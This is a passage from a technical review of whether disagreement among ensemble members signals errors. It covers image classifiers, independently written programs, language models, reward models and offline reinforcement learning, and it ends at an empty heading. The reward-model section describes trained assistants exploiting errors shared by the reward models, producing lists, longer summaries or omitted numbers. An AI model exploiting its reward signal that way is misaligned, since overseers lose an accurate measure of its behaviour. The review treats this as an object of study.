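If two members both give "cat" and "dog" 50% each, U is 0.5 for the average prediction and the variance is zero. If one member is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average prediction and its U are the same, but all of the 0.5 is variance. If disagreement measures unfamiliarity, the variance should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when each member is equally unsure on both.

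Abe and colleagues tested this with ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images belonged to the same classes as the training images but came from newly collected test sets or other sources, or were artificially distorted. As in earlier studies, variance was higher on these images overall. But among images with the same average U across members, variance was nearly identical for familiar and unfamiliar images. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Overall variance was higher only because the unfamiliar sets contained more images on which each member was unsure by itself.

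For contrast, Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even when they compared inputs with the same amount of noise.

The result matters most when a network is confidently wrong. The equation allows confident members to disagree, and if five members were each certain of a different class, the variance would be 0.8. But their variance on an unfamiliar image is typically about the same as on a familiar image that they classify with equal confidence. Confident members are mostly right on familiar images and therefore mostly agree. So when all five members are confident about an unfamiliar image, its unfamiliarity adds almost nothing to their disagreement. This holds only on average, so disagreement can still expose some confident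 mistakes. Abe and colleagues also tested only images that belonged to one of the classes, so their result may not extend to inputs outside those classes.

In one comparison, an ensemble of four networks and a single larger network improved on a small network by similar amounts on the same images, with a correlation between the two improvements of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. Since the variance between ensemble members equals the expected gain from averaging, high disagreement seems to mark the images on which a bigger network would do better. It is less clear that it marks the images that a bigger network would also get wrong.

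Abe and colleagues mixed architectures in ensembles of four drawn from 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures, and in others drawn from 78 ImageNet networks, choosing members of similar accuracy. These ensembles were no more accurate on unfamiliar images than one would predict for a single network that matched their accuracy on familiar ones.

The equation has a simple form for value networks. If a game has no draws and v is the estimated result between −1 and +1, it becomes

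1 − (average v)² = variance of v + average of (1 − v²)

If every member rates a position between 0.98 and the maximum of 1, which corresponds to a winning chance of at least 99%, arithmetic limits the standard deviation of their ratings to 0.01, whoever is really winning. The image experiments can't show whether value networks also follow the empirical pattern, in which members disagree no more on strange positions than on ordinary ones at the same level of confidence.

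### Larger members disagree less

Disagreement also depends on how much averaging each member already does internally. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) first shows this effect in an artificial setting. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treated each group's averaged prediction as one member. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the larger the groups were, the less they disagreed with each other.

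If the predictions of single networks trained with different seeds have variance t on some input, the average predictions of separate groups of M networks have variance t/M. For groups of twelve, the standard deviation is 29% of that for single networks. As M grows, the groups' averages converge to the same prediction, whether or not it is correct.

Grouping the 24 networks doesn't change their total disagreement, which is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within groups. It only moves disagreement from the first term to the second. But someone who sees only the group averages can't recover the disagreement within groups. Averaging reduces the part of the error that comes from the seed and leaves the part that comes from the input. If the errors of single networks have a correlation of 0.6, the errors of averages over twelve networks have a correlation of about 0.95 (0.6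 / (0.6 + 0.4/12)).

Disagreement between ensemble members also falls as the individual networks get wider. Kirsch repeated an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, training ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST and widening their hidden layers by up to 64 times. Accuracy hardly changed, but disagreement fell, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothes and house numbers. Kirsch suggests that a wide network is an implicit ensemble, which would make an ensemble of wide networks an ensemble of ensembles. Each network's layers add up the contributions of many units, so parts of the network may act like members whose differences are averaged away before the output.

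To test this, Kirsch extracted ten sub-models from one trained wide network, each using a mask that kept some rows and columns of the weights and removed the rest. The method searched for masks that differed from one another and whose sub-models still classified the training digits well. The ten sub-models disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks.

That is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. The search is designed to find sub-models that differ, so some of their disagreement may come from the search itself. The recovered disagreement also wasn't clearly useful. The sub-models' averaged prediction was worse than the original network's entropy at separating digits from clothes. Kirsch also split large pretrained image classifiers by removing the step that averages over image regions, which left up to 49 regional predictions for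 ResNet-type networks. Disagreement among the regional predictions was better than the original network's entropy at ranking images by likely error, but calibration got worse, and most of the advantage disappeared after a standard adjustment of the confidence levels.

A fall in disagreement does not necessarily make the ranking of inputs worse. In the MNIST experiment, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from clothes, because disagreement fell on both, but Fellaji and Pennerath found a clear deterioration for similar networks on CIFAR-10. A lower confidence bound also depends on the size of the standard deviation, not just its rank, so a designer who tunes the multiplier on small value networks and then switches to larger ones could get a bound much less cautious than intended.

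### Cheap members and members with different data

Training five full networks costs five times as much as training one, so there are many cheaper substitutes. BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix W for each layer and gives member i two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's weight in row a and column b is

W(a, b) · rᵢ(a) · sᵢ(b)

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need 1,048,576 weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, slightly more than a single network. However, each BatchEnsemble member can only rescale whole rows and columns of the shared matrix.

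*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri et al., 2026) compares the members of a BatchEnsemble with those of a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10. Disagreement is measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is zero when all members predict the same probabilities. The last column of the table gives the entropy of an ordinary single network's predictions.

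| Test images | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Entropy of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.073 |
| Strongly distorted CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.327 |
| House numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.480 |

Disagreement between BatchEnsemble's members is almost zero on familiar images and rises on unfamiliar ones, but stays very low. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same answer. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that the original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with larger networks and much longer training, though it did not measure disagreement. The question of whether members really differ also applies to computationally efficient ensembles in reinforcement learning.

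The deep ensemble's results support both sides of the earlier argument. Its disagreement is 4.8 times as high on distorted images as on ordinary ones and 7.5 times as high on house numbers. A single network's entropy rises by similar factors, 4.5 and 6.6, so most of the increase could have been predicted without an ensemble. These averages fit the finding by Abe and colleagues, although they don't test it image by image. The rise in disagreement is also too small to keep the ensemble well calibrated. On the distorted images, it was right 57.5% of the time, with a calibration error of about 21 points.

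Training each member on different data is another common way to make the members differ, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrap resampling made their ensembles worse. A member trained on a bootstrap sample learns from only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

Medical imaging often uses a milder version, five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and trains each of five networks on all but one part. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty when outlining organs or tumors. Of the ten that claimed to use deep ensembles, seven had used networks from different folds. Any two such networks share three quarters of their training data, so their training sets differ less than the phrase "different folds" suggests.

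Kirscher and colleagues compared five networks trained on different folds with five trained on the same data with different seeds, using three sets of medical images. Both kinds of ensemble drew equally accurate outlines. The networks that differed only by seed were better calibrated by 1.3 to 2.6 points. They were also slightly better at identifying failed cases, though this difference was within the statistical uncertainty. On two of the three datasets, the fold networks' uncertainty was a slightly better match for the places where human experts disagreed. Neither kind was consistently better on images from other hospitals or with unusual disease. The comparison is imperfect because each fold network also had 20% less data, but it gives little reason to expect that leaving out a random fifth of the training set will protect against unfamiliar inputs.

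Folds also make it harder to check whether disagreement accompanies error. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain tumor images, points out that a case held out from one fold network was usually in the training data of the others. It therefore uses three networks with different seeds and holds out the same cases from all of them. Measuring how often disagreement between value networks accompanies a real error would require the same arrangement, with whole games held out from every member.

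### Shortcuts that every member learns

Random subsets of the data don't help if the same misleading pattern runs through all of it. Hidayat (2026) built such a pattern in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The training pictures show black MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs, and each digit has its own set of N photographs. A network can learn the shape of the digit or memorize which photographs belong to which digit. At test time, the same photographs appear behind the wrong digits. N controls how hard the shortcut is to learn.

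With one or two photographs per digit, small convolutional networks followed the background almost every time, and an ensemble of eight did no better. With four photographs per digit, a single network got 37.5% of the test pictures right and the ensemble got 42.1%. The largest gain came with eight photographs per digit, where using the ensemble instead of a single network raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% and cut the share of answers that followed the background from 26.9% to 16.3%. With 32 or more, single networks were already above 91% accuracy, so an ensemble could add little.

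Hidayat did not measure disagreement, but a simple model of the experiment shows how it should behave. Suppose a fraction q of all random seeds produces a network that follows the shortcut on a given picture, and the rest produce networks that read the digit correctly. Give the first answer the value 1 and the second the value 0. The variance between networks is then

q(1 − q)

When an image is familiar and no network gets it wrong, disagreement is zero. As the share of networks that are wrong grows, disagreement rises until half are wrong, then falls. It returns to zero when the networks from every seed make the same mistake, so moving further from the training data can reduce disagreement.

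As q rises, extra members stop improving the vote before they stop improving detection. At q = 0.9, a majority is almost certain to be wrong, but all members agree on the wrong answer only 59% of the time in an ensemble of five and 35% of the time in an ensemble of ten. At q = 0.99, all ten members agree on it 90% of the time, so a warning is unlikely.

In Hidayat's experiment, q is near 1 mostly because of what the members have in common. Larger networks were more prone to the shortcut, perhaps because they could memorize more photographs. Two bigger designs had single-network accuracies of 13.0% and 26.6% at N = 8. The results above come from training on squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, the reported differences imply an accuracy at N = 8 of about 38% for one network and 37% for eight, so the ensemble brought no benefit. These numbers depend on one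 training recipe and an artificial shortcut that never fails during training. Still, the digits were readable, and a network trained on digits without backgrounds got about 94%. The ensembles therefore failed because their members had all learned the easier rule, which is also a plausible explanation for Go networks' failures on rings.

### Training members to disagree

If different seeds all find the same shortcut, the training objective can reward a second member for finding something else. D-BAT, introduced by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, does this with an extra set of unfamiliar images that need no labels. It trains the first network normally. The second must classify the training images correctly and also disagree with the first on the extra images. For two classes, if the networks give the first class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the second network minimizes

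training loss + α · average of −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

where the average runs over the extra images and α sets the weight of disagreement. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two networks would choose different classes if each drew its answer at random from its own prediction.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove, in a simple case, that training a second network to contradict the first on extra images makes it use a different feature. Suppose color and shape predict the label equally well in training, and the first network uses only color. The extra images include some where color and shape point to different answers. To fit the training data and still contradict the first network on these images, the second network has to use shape. The proof depends on such images, because if color and shape also went together in the extra set, both rules would give the same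 answers there.

The D-BAT paper reports a test on colored digits, where each digit always had the same color in training and a random color in the test. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, close to guessing, while the better of two D-BAT networks reached 90.2%. In another version, the training and test sets had only the digits 0 to 4, and the extra images on which the networks learned to disagree showed the digits 5 to 9 in random colors. Accuracy still rose from 27.1% to 90.1%, so the extra images didn't have to come from the test distribution.

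D-BAT's gains on real images varied. An ordinary ensemble of two models had 80.9% accuracy at detecting tumors in tissue from a new hospital. D-BAT raised this to 91.9% with unlabeled images from that hospital, but only to 85.9% with images from a different one. On photographs of household objects, it raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 52.7%.

D-BAT also made the members less confident on unfamiliar images, which makes their confidence more useful as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as extra images, and tested on CIFAR-100. An ordinary deep ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 0.9 on the CIFAR-100 images, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy on familiar images was slightly lower, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

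However, the second network can satisfy the objective without learning anything useful. If the extra images are easy to tell apart from the training images, it can keep using color and reverse its answer whenever a picture looks unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues list this as the main limitation. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) similarly note in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything but rely on the same evidence.

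DivDis trains several output heads on one network to be statistically independent rather than to disagree. It penalizes the mutual information between their predictions on unlabeled images from the target distribution. Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another, so it is as high for heads that always give opposite answers as for identical heads. DivDis then uses a few labeled target images to choose which head to keep.

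Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird images, using a training set in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. An ordinary two-member ensemble scored 34.8%, or 36.0% when they used labeled images to choose the better member, while DivDis scored 82.4%. Choosing the better ordinary member helped little because neither had learned to classify images by the bird itself. DivDis did much worse on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier method tuned with extra labels.

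Both methods are attractive for game programs because, unlike DVERGE, they don't require knowing who is winning in the extra positions. But two networks that must differ on every unfamiliar board will also differ where the first was right, so their disagreement would flag many harmless positions. The extra set also has to contain boards on which a sound rule and a flawed one give different answers. In Go, that means including rings, or something close enough to them, before anyone knows that rings are the problem. If a better way of counting liberties is much harder to learn than recognizing an unusual board, the second network may just learn to reverse its evaluation on unusual boards.

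## Shared errors in systems built by separate teams

When one team trains all the members of an ensemble, they share most design decisions even if their seeds, data samples and training objectives differ. Having separate teams build the members varies those decisions too, and should make the members about as different as anyone can make them without knowing their weaknesses. Even so, the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo come from separate teams and all misjudge rings. An adversary found that weakness by looking for one. Experiments on ordinary software and on language models show how often separately built systems fail together when nobody is trying to fool them.

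### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of the assumption that Eckhardt and Lee had questioned in theory. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They did not discuss the program with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

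The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. To test independence, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

and the probability that at least two fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255. Dividing the excess by its standard deviation under independence, √(nP(1 − P)) for n inputs, gives 100.5, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

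The excess is even more extreme for larger groups. At the same failure rates, three or more independent versions would fail together on fewer than one input in a million, but this happened on 704. A shared university doesn't explain the excess either, because versions from different universities also failed together. One California version failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia version failed on, while independence would imply 0.3 joint failures for that pair.

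About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But the same mistake doesn't always produce the same failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. This made versions fail together only eight times.

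### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of multi-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA criticized the Knight and Leveson experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers objections that Knight and Leveson selected. The critics argued that the student programmers had followed no proper development method, that the program was too small and that testing was inadequate. They also pointed to their own later six-version experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

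Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. They also objected that the researchers in the later UCLA experiment counted identical faults rather than joint failures and never tested whether versions failed independently. The distinction matters because many joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. This is what one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's argument, since some inputs are hard for many reasons.

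The best reply to the critics is that a NASA-led group, which included one of them, tested 20 versions from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The critics could still be right that a stricter development method would reduce joint failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it.

Majority voting among three versions still cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17 compared with the average single version, to about 0.004% of inputs. If failures had been independent, it would have cut the rate by a factor of more than 600. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require, because joint failures at that level are too rare to show up in any practical number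 of tests.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting attempts passed the 200 tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller. Of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

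Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. However, 10,296 of those trios contain at least two versions that never failed individually, so the third could never outvote them. Voting removed the largest individual failure count, 10,469, but at least one trio in twenty still failed on 419 inputs, probably because of the circle mistake.

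### The same wrong answer

Language models offer a much larger sample of separately built systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. The paper measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, and used a regression to estimate what raised that rate.

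| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if they chose wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +7.6 points | not estimated |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

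Two models are more alike when they share a developer or architecture, but models from different companies still agree far more often than chance. On Helm, accuracy matters much more to this agreement than who built the model. Models with different names may also share an origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

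In a third test, 20 models rated how well resumes matched job descriptions, with human ratings as the standard. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. The models' ratings are more like a value network's outputs, but the human ratings are subjective.

### Adjusting for chance

Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure agreement beyond what the models' accuracies predict. Let c be the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and let a₁ and a₂ be their accuracies. If each question has n options, and the models are independent and spread their wrong answers evenly, they should agree on a share

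e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

The adjusted agreement is

κ = (c − e)/(1 − e)

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 if all answers are identical. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to the options instead of their final choices.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get 80 right. They are both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, and on 9 of those 12 they choose the same wrong option. Then c is 0.81, e is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, and κ is about 0.45. If they had never chosen the same wrong option, κ would be only 0.19. The correlation between their failures is 0.5 in both cases, because it does not depend on which wrong answer each model gives. When the models only judge who is winning a game without draws, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

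Almost all models tend to choose certain wrong options, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance level for each pair from the answers of all the other models. This is a sensible way to test whether two models are unusually similar, but it would lead someone building an ensemble to underestimate the risk of shared errors, because a vote fails just as badly when all the models choose the same wrong option.

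### Do better models fail more alike?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Adjusted agreement rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and using an architecture other than the usual transformer did not seem to be enough to avoid it. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler measure.

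Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. The stronger models' programs failed less like those of other models, the opposite of the pattern on multiple-choice tests. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice test gives every model the same tempting wrong answers, while a programming problem gives none.

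Majority votes of five programs written by different models achieved only 44% of the improvement in reliability expected from independent failures. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure was 24%. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt made little difference. Failures were more alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the strongest model reached alone.

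### Measurements on 2026 models

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models available in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a pool of 15 models, failures on a mix of benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder benchmark the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so choosing models from different families reduced the correlation only slightly.

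Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. A few of these failures could be mistakes in the answer key, and 17 cases leave a wide margin of error. But pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the members fail together. Suppose three models each fail half the time, with zero correlation between every pair. They never all fail together if the number of failures on each question is always even, but they all fail on a quarter of the questions if it is always odd.

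The squared error of an average of value networks depends only on the members' individual errors and their pairwise correlations, but the probability that all the members are wrong together depends on the joint distribution of their errors. A designer could therefore measure every pairwise correlation correctly and still underestimate how often the whole ensemble is wrong with no disagreement to signal the error.

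Other 2026 results suggest that shared errors extend well beyond mathematics:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges of which of two answers was better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a less accurate model with downloadable weights, it was only 0.07, so a designer could get more diversity at some cost in accuracy.
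- On questions about Colombian law, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4%.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between 15 small models that estimated numerical quantities, after reducing the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike. These correlations use each model's average over repeated answers, which removes random variation, so the correlation between single answers should be lower.

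*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. But a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so part of this correlation may come from the events themselves. The same problem would arise from measuring value networks' errors against the results of individual games instead of the positions' true values.

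### Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. They then train another language model to earn high scores, and this training can exploit the reward model's mistakes much as a search exploits a value network's mistakes.

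In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of changing the random seed in pretraining and in fine-tuning. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models at each size, all about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The table shows how often two of them chose the same summary as the best of 64, which would happen 1.6% of the time by chance.

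| Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% |

The pretraining seed therefore makes a large difference even when the architecture and the source of the text stay the same. Eisenstein and colleagues also selected summaries by the average score of five large reward models. A still larger reward model scored the selected summaries higher than those of the original language model 90.0% of the time when the five had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the selection.

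The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences, so it might have shared some of the members' errors. In evaluations by a separate language model not trained on this preference data, ensembles with different pretraining seeds also did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on an assistant's answers.

Reward models pretrained with different seeds still shared important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well with an ensemble of these models, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In one summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The individual models rewarded the same habits, so averaging their scores didn't help.

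The preference data probably explain some of these shared errors. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward models seem to have extended that preference far beyond the lengths in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly links reward models' excessive preference for certain styles to patterns in their training data. In its tests, models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time.

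Nobody appears to have directly repeated the comparison of seeds, but later studies confirm that pretraining has a lasting effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families on identical preference data. The Llama reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and success, and the Gemma ones to words about love and friendship. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that reward models tend to favor text from the language model they started from, regardless of the preference data. Building an ensemble from different pretrained models should therefore vary these biases, but it wouldn't remove a bias toward long answers that every member had learned from the same human choices.

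## Training targets and independence in ensembles of action-value functions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents use an action-value function, written Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. It scores actions much as a value network scores positions, and researchers often train several together for the same reasons they train ensembles of value networks. Even when the members of such an ensemble have different seeds, data and architectures, they can share errors through their training labels, because the labels usually come from the networks themselves.

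### Labels made from estimates

AlphaZero waits for the end of the game and labels each position with the result. An action-value function usually gets its label after a single step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the label is

y = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the policy would choose next, and the discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The target is bootstrapped because it uses the network's own estimate in place of the actual later rewards. This lets the agent learn before those rewards arrive, but any error in Q(s′, π(s′)) becomes part of the label for the earlier state.

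Bootstrap resampling gives each ensemble member its own random sample of the data, whatever the labels are. Despite the similar name, it is different from bootstrapping the training targets, and an ensemble can use either without the other.

Label errors do the most damage in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behavior. The record covers only some actions, so the estimates for the others are partly guesswork, and a policy that maximizes Q drifts toward actions whose estimates are too high. An online agent would soon discover the mistake by trying those actions, but an offline agent can't, so it copies the inflated values into the labels for earlier states. If choosing the action with the highest estimate adds an average error of b at every step, the total overestimate is γb/(1 − γ), or 99b when γ is 0.99.

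The effect is large in practice. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports results on 18 datasets from simulated running and hopping robots, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Imitating the recorded behavior averaged 49.9, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with two action-value functions, averaged 16.2.

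The policy in this setting resembles a weak adaptive attacker because training unintentionally rewards it for finding actions that the ensemble overrates. A cautious estimate, such as a lower confidence bound or the members' lowest output, protects the agent only if the members don't all overrate the same actions.

### Shared and independent targets

A two-state example, adapted from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), shows why the source of the training targets matters. State 1 always leads to state 2 without reward, and the data don't determine the value of state 2. Two ensemble members estimate that value at 0.2 and 0.8. If each member learns from its own estimate, they will also value state 1 at 0.2 and 0.8 (ignoring the discount), so the ensemble's uncertainty about state 2 carries back to state 1. If both learn from their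 average, both will value state 1 at 0.5. They then agree on state 1 despite having no new information, and they share any error in the average.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analyzed a common variant in which the shared label is also pessimistic. They compared two ways of computing it:

independent target for member i: yᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

shared target for all members: y = r + γ · [mean of Q(s′, π(s′)) − standard deviation of Q(s′, π(s′))]

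Both methods ultimately rate an action by the members' mean minus their standard deviation. In the two-state example, the shared target for state 1 is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Sharing the target removes the members' disagreement about state 1 but keeps the caution by lowering the estimate, so it appears harmless.

It stops being harmless when the caution passes through many steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues worked this out for extremely wide networks that differ only in their starting parameters, because theory can then predict the result of training exactly. Let eᵢ be a list with one number for each next action in the data. The number is the part of member i's random starting function that remains at that action after the member has fitted the labels. Let the matrix C describe how the networks generalize, so that each entry says how far a higher label at one recorded action raises the estimate for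 a next action. Repeated training on bootstrapped targets then multiplies by

B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

The two methods end with the same estimate before any penalty. Their penalties are

independent: √(average over members of (B·eᵢ)²)

shared: B · √(average over members of eᵢ²)

where the squares and roots apply to each number in the list separately. The step from a later state to an earlier one is called a backup, and B collects all the backups. With independent targets, each member's own deviation goes through the backups, and the spread is measured at the end. A root of averaged squares can't be negative, so the penalty is never a bonus. With shared targets, the spread comes first and the backups follow. If B contains negative entries, they can turn a positive spread into a negative penalty, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate.

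Negative entries arise because lowering a label at one point can raise a network's output at another. A shared pessimistic label can raise that output in every member at once, and their disagreement doesn't reflect the increase. Suppose the penalty for action 1 depends on its own deviation, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, and on −0.9 times the deviation of action 2, which has a standard deviation of 1. The shared method computes a penalty of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is a bonus of 0.8 for an action whose value is poorly known. If the two deviations are uncorrelated, the independent method computes a penalty of √(0.1² + 0.9²), or about 0.91.

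Shared targets can also make the penalty for uncertainty far too large. If all the entries are positive, the shared method adds up standard deviations, whereas uncorrelated deviations partly cancel. Over a hundred steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, again without the discount, the shared penalty is 10 and the independent penalty is 1. Changing the multiplier for the standard deviation can't fix both faults.

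Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear models on random data to check that the bonus can occur. In 221 of 1,000 runs, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one action. Each run had only 25 recorded steps, with 60 numbers describing each state and action, so this frequency is weak evidence of how often the bonus occurs in realistic tasks.

The other toy problem is a line from −1 to 1 with a reward near the right end, a policy that always moves right, and no data from the middle third. A good estimate of uncertainty should be small to the right of the gap, grow from right to left across it, and stay high on the left, because an agent starting there still has to cross the gap. Sixty-four networks with independent targets produced this pattern. Shared targets also gave sensible lower bounds, so the fault doesn't appear in every problem.

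In the same experiment, the networks' disagreement nearly vanished as they grew wider in the way the theorem assumes, much as it did in the wide classifiers that Kirsch studied. A different parameter scaling preserved the disagreement. The theorem explains why the order of the two operations matters, but its idealized networks poorly predict how much real ones disagree.

### Results in mazes

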